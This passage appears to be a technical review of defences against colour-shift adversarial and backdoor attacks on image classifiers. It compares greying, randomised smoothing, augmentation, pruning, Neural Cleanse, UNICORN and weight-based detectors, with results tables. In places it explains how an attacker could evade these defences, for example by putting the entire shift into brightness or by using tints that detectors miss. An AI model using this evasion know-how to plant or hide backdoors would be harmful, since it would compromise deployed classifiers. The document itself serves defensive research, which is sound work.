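Removing the colour altogether worked much better. Jiang and colleagues converted each incoming picture to grey, then used a colourisation network called DDColor to add plausible new colours. They trained DDColor on three different sets of pictures to see how much the defender's data mattered. The results, in per cent, were:

| DDColor trained on | Pictures | Accuracy of the clean model | CSAA success rate | CSBA success rate |
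|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clean data set | CIFAR-10 | 88.3 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| The clean data set | CIFAR-100 | 66.3 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| The poisoned data set | CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| The poisoned data set | CIFAR-100 | 63.3 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| Other photographs | CIFAR-10 | 79.7 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| Other photographs | CIFAR-100 | 56.5 | 13.9 | 5.0 |

With suitable training data, the defence lowers the clean model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points. A defender who unknowingly trains DDColor on the poisoned pictures still gets most of the benefit. Training it on unrelated photographs lowers accuracy by about ten points, because the new colours don't match what the classifier learned. The defence also reduced the success rates of two earlier adversarial colour attacks to between 8% and 15%.

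Jiang and colleagues also trained the classifier on randomly recoloured pictures to prepare it for DDColor's output, which may explain part of the drop. That training did little on its own, so greying the images probably accounts for most of it.

The CSAA figures are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-100, the defended model mislabels at least 34% of pictures without any attack, yet the attack's success rates against it are only 11% to 16%. These rates, unlike those for the undefended model, must leave out most of the pictures that the model mislabels anyway.

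The backdoor's remaining success rates are low but not negligible. If the backdoored CIFAR-100 model spread its ordinary errors evenly over the 99 wrong classes, it would assign about 0.3% to 0.5% of pictures to the target class. The measured rates of 3.0% to 6.8% are roughly 9 to 18 times higher, so the trigger still seems to have some effect.

### Changes in brightness get through

Greying removes colour but keeps brightness. By the usual conversion formula, a shift t changes the grey value of a pixel by

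0.30t₁ + 0.59t₂ + 0.11t₃

Greying removes almost all of the shift (0.05, −0.03, 0.08), which changes the grey value by only 0.006. But it removes none of the shift (0.10, 0.10, 0.10), which changes the grey value by 0.10 and is within the default PSNR limit of 20 dB. Recolouring would not undo this second shift either, because colourisation networks normally keep the lightness of their input and add only the colour.

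Both attacks can work through brightness alone. Jiang and colleagues tested both on MNIST's greyscale digits. CSAA succeeded on 85.8% of pictures against an AlexNet that was 98.9% accurate, and CSBA succeeded on all of them. An attacker who expects the greying defence could therefore put the whole shift into brightness.

MNIST favours the attacker, though, because its digits have black backgrounds, and a shift that turns black to grey produces a picture unlike any in the training set. Photographs vary in exposure, so a clean classifier trained on them may resist a change in brightness. But a model trained on poisoned data can still learn that change as a trigger if the poisoned pictures are consistently brighter than the rest.

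A fair test would restrict both attacks to brightness changes on colour photographs and let CSAA's swarm query the complete system, including the greying step. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the swarm could query the defended system. If it searched against the undefended model, nothing in the search favoured brightness changes, and the low success rates show only that the defence stops attackers who don't expect it.

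Simple arithmetic suggests a way to remove brightness shifts too. Suppose a classifier subtracts each picture's own average colour μ before doing anything else. A shifted picture has the average μ + t, so

(x + t) − (μ + t) = x − μ

and the shift disappears. Ordinary preprocessing subtracts an average over the whole data set, which is the same for every picture and cancels nothing. If the developer also did this during training, the poisoned pictures would lose their tint and only their false labels would remain. The method has costs: the model could no longer use average colour as a clue, pixels clipped at black or white would not cancel exactly, and a uniform shift in HSV would not cancel at all. Jiang and colleagues did not test it.

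### Proving that a shift cannot work

The results so far cover only particular attacks, and a better search might still succeed. A certified defence proves that no shift within a given range can change the label. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof. It extends the random-shift defence by adding many random shifts s to a picture instead of one, classifying each result and returning the most common label.

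If the three components of s come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p above one half, then no shift t can change the outcome of the vote as long as

√(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²) < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.128. The shift (0.05, −0.03, 0.08) has a length of 0.099, so the certificate covers it. To cover every RGB shift within the 20 dB limit, whose lengths go up to 0.173, p has to be at least 0.96. The same formula with a single component covers brightness. In practice the defender estimates p from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

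An ordinary model would often miss that target. Random shifts of up to ±0.2 (standard deviation 0.115) reduced the clean CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 69%, so the vote must be far from unanimous for many pictures. Training on shifted pictures should help. The proof also requires two successive shifts to be equivalent to a single combined shift, which clipping at black or white prevents.

Hue is easier to certify than saturation because it wraps around. Suppose the defender classifies copies of the image at hue shifts spread evenly around the whole colour wheel, then takes a vote. An attacker's hue shift only rotates this set of shifts, which already covers every position, so the vote cannot change except through rounding. Saturation doesn't wrap around, and clipping it destroys information. For example, adding 0.3 to a saturation of 0.8 gives 1 after clipping, and subtracting 0.3 then gives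 0.7 instead of the original 0.8.

The guarantee applies to any classifier, including a backdoored one. If the certified range is larger than the trigger's colour shift, the classifier must give the tinted and untinted pictures the same label. But some of the random shifts would imitate or cancel a backdoored model's trigger, so the vote could be too close to certify anything. Jiang and colleagues did not test certified defences against CSAA or CSBA.

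### Training on shifted pictures

Two studies seem to disagree about how well colour augmentation, which adds recoloured pictures to the training data, defends against colour attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 network on original and colour-shifted CIFAR-10 pictures. It was 89.9% accurate on ordinary pictures. Under their random search it was 69.1% accurate, compared with 5.7% for the network without this training. When Jiang and colleagues trained on recoloured pictures, CSAA still succeeded on 91% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 90% of CIFAR-100 pictures, and CSBA succeeded on 91% and 88%.

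The range of colour shifts used in training probably explains part of the difference. Hosseini and Poovendran drew hue shifts from the whole colour wheel and saturation shifts from −1 to 1, the same kinds of shift their attack uses. Jiang and colleagues limited both shifts to 30% in their conference paper, and their journal article repeats the conference paper's backdoor results. Training on hue and saturation shifts also leaves out most changes in brightness, which an RGB or LUV shift can include.

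The 2018 attack also has a weaker search, because it tries colour shifts at random, whereas CSAA uses the model's probabilities to choose which shifts to try next. Training on random shifts makes the model reliable on typical colours, but a guided search looks for the rare ones that still cause errors. No experiment has varied the range and the search separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

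The backdoor results by colour space support the explanation based on range. Augmenting hue and saturation lowered the success rate of HSV triggers by almost 13 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a larger drop than for any other colour space. The success rate of XYZ triggers fell by only 2 points on CIFAR-10.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives augmentation because tinted and ordinary pictures still have different colour styles afterwards. Whether they do depends on the range of the augmentation. If the developer rotates the hue of every training picture by a random amount from the whole colour wheel, a picture poisoned with a hue shift and its original are equally likely to end up with any given hue. This should prevent a network from learning a trigger that only changes hue, but not one that also changes brightness or saturation.

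Two general methods, MixUp and StyleMix, were no more effective. MixUp trains on blends of two pictures, and StyleMix also mixes their styles. Both attacks still succeeded on at least 90% of pictures.

### Adversarial training against colour and noise together

Augmentation uses random changes, whereas adversarial training uses changes chosen to fool the model. A developer would like one model that resists both pixel noise and colour changes. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, find that these aims conflict. They compared methods on CIFAR-100 with a strong pixel attack and with ACE, an adversarial attack that changes colours consistently across the picture. The accuracies under attack, in per cent, were:

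| Training method | Under the pixel attack | Under the colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| MNG | 4.7 | 30.3 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 37.4 |

Xie and colleagues explain this using the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the picture. A small amount of pixel noise can raise the loss roughly in proportion to the length of g, so a model that resists noise needs a short gradient. To resist colour changes, the model needs g to be perpendicular to every direction in which colours can change. To classify at all, it must also respond to some useful direction u, a condition they write as g · u ≥ C.

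The shortest possible gradient has length C/‖u‖, but under the colour condition the length is at least C/d, where d is the distance from u to the colour directions. For example, let u = (3, 4) and C = 20, with the first axis as the colour direction. The shortest gradient is (2.4, 3.2), with length 4. If the first component has to be zero, the shortest is (0, 5), with length 5, so resistance to colour changes makes the model in this example 25% more sensitive to pixel noise.

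How much performance a model loses by resisting colour shifts depends on how many colour directions it must ignore and how much it relies on them. Uniform RGB shifts take up only three of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, so resisting them should do little harm unless the model depends heavily on average colour. Xie and colleagues train against more flexible colour attacks, including ReColorAdv and the 2018 hue and saturation shift.

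The TaFD defence relies on the fact that pixel noise is mostly high-frequency, while colour changes are mostly low-frequency. A small classifier predicts the type of attack from the picture, and the network then processes the picture through layers specialised for that type. TaFD's average accuracy under attack was up to 11.3 points higher than that of the best competing method. However, it classified fewer than 40% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly under the colour attack, and it was not tested against CSAA or any backdoor.

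Adversarial training may make a model less resistant to backdoors. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a trade-off between resistance to adversarial examples and resistance to backdoors. Whether this trade-off applies to colour triggers is unknown.

### Looking for poisoned examples

Inspecting the training data can help only against the backdoor. Spectral Signature does this with the internal representations that a trained network gives to the pictures. For a group of pictures with representations h₁ to h_n and average h̄, it finds the direction v in which they vary most and gives each picture the score

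sᵢ = [v · (hᵢ − h̄)]²

If the trigger moves the poisoned pictures far in one direction, v points that way and those pictures get the highest scores. The developer removes them and trains again.

Jiang and colleagues calculated such scores for 5,000 clean and 500 tinted pictures and found no clear gap between them. Following the WaNet paper, they argue that a patch affects a few neurons strongly while a tint affects most neurons a little, so natural variation between pictures can hide the difference. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many neurons the tint affects.

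The method also needs poisoned pictures to be a minority of the target class, because it treats them as outliers. On ImageNet, CSBA's usual poisoning rate puts far more poisoned pictures than real members in the target class, so the real members would look like the outliers. A developer would notice the problem there just by counting the pictures in each class.

### Repairing or inspecting the finished model

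Fine-Pruning is based on the assumption that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. The defender runs clean pictures through the model, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activity and removes the least active ones. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, this lowered the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to under 1%. Jiang and colleagues removed neurons until accuracy had dropped by more than 8%, but the colour backdoor's success rate stayed above the accuracy throughout.

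Jiang and colleagues don't explain this failure. A likely reason is that photographs have colour casts of their own, so the neurons that respond to a tint are also active on clean pictures and the defender keeps them. The original method also retrains the pruned model on clean data, which they don't mention doing, so the complete procedure might work better.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class c, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, that turn clean pictures into members of that class:

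x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

The defence looks for the smallest possible mask for each class. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. An anomaly score above 2 counts as suspicious, but the colour backdoor scored below that, close to a clean model.

The formula can't describe a uniform shift because it changes a pixel by m(p − x), which depends on the pixel's value, x. With m = 0.1 and p = 1, a value of 0.2 rises by 0.08 and a value of 0.7 by only 0.03, whereas a uniform shift would raise both equally. To imitate a tint even roughly, the mask has to cover the whole picture, but the method searches for unusually small masks.

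### Reconstructing triggers that change the whole picture

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extend this search to other kinds of trigger. They first convert the picture into another representation with a function φ, apply the mask and the pattern there, and convert the result back:

x′ = φ⁻¹[(1 − m)φ(x) + mp]

Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse during the search. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the altered picture must stay similar to the original. The search also requires the model to give the target class whatever else is in the picture, because a backdoor overrides the ordinary content. Without this requirement, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94% to 65% in one test.

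The defender needs the model and ten clean pictures per class. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the reconstructed triggers had these success rates, in per cent:

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 photo filter | 63.6 | 96.5 |
| Kelvin photo filter | 67.5 | 94.6 |
| Moon photo filter | 73.9 | 97.5 |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 55.8 | 99.3 |

Wang and colleagues did not test a uniform colour shift, but their formula can express one. Let φ(x) = e^−x, set the pattern to 0 and choose m = 1 − e^−t. The result is

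x′ = −ln(e^−t · e^−x) = x + t

For t = 0.1, the mask value is 0.095 at every pixel, within the 10% limit. A negative shift works the same way with φ(x) = eˣ. Whether the two networks would find such a function in practice is an open question.

A high success rate shows that UNICORN found a transformation that works. Because clean models can have natural backdoors, the defender also has to check that the search fails on comparable clean models.

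### Recent detection methods

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, avoid reconstructing the trigger and examine only the weights of the final layer. That layer gives class i the score wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where h is the picture's internal representation. If the trigger changes h by δ, the target class c beats another class j when

(w_c − w_j) · h + (w_c − w_j) · δ + (b_c − b_j) > 0

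The first term usually favours the correct class, so poisoned training has to increase the other two. This can make the target class's weights or its constant b_c unusually large. The detector combines up to 62 such signs and compares the result with known clean models.

The new detector identified 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1.0% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. Neural Cleanse found 45.3% of the same backdoored models and flagged 13.8% of the clean ones. The new detector was weakest on CIFAR-10, at 88.3%. The argument behind it doesn't depend on the trigger's appearance, so it could apply to colour shifts. However, Yu and colleagues tested BppAttack but no uniform colour shift, and they poisoned 10% of the training data, twice the usual rate for CSBA.

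Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen methods for removing backdoors against eight attacks, in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer methods did not clearly improve on two early ones, and results varied widely with the data set, the network and the attack. None of the attacks used a uniform colour shift, so the results are little help in choosing a method to remove a backdoor triggered by one.

Vision transformers need separate treatment, since defences designed for convolutional networks work much less well on them. Karayalçin and colleagues compared the internal activations of clean pictures and their triggered copies, and took the average difference r as the direction of the trigger. They then removed this direction from each weight matrix W that writes to the model's main internal representation. If r has length 1, the new matrix is

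W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point. The defender has to know the trigger to calculate r, so Karayalçin and colleagues present this as an analysis, not a defence. They also propose a detector that needs only the model's weights and works for faint triggers such as WaNet and BppAttack. They tested neither method on a uniform colour shift.

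A vision transformer first multiplies the pixels of each patch by a fixed matrix, so a uniform RGB shift adds the same vector to every patch of every picture. Whatever shift t the attacker chooses, this vector is a combination of three vectors, one for each colour channel. A defender could calculate all three from the model's weights and remove them without knowing the trigger. This would also block adversarial RGB shifts, except for the effects of clipping pixel values. But it would remove colour information too, and nobody has measured how much accuracy the model would lose.
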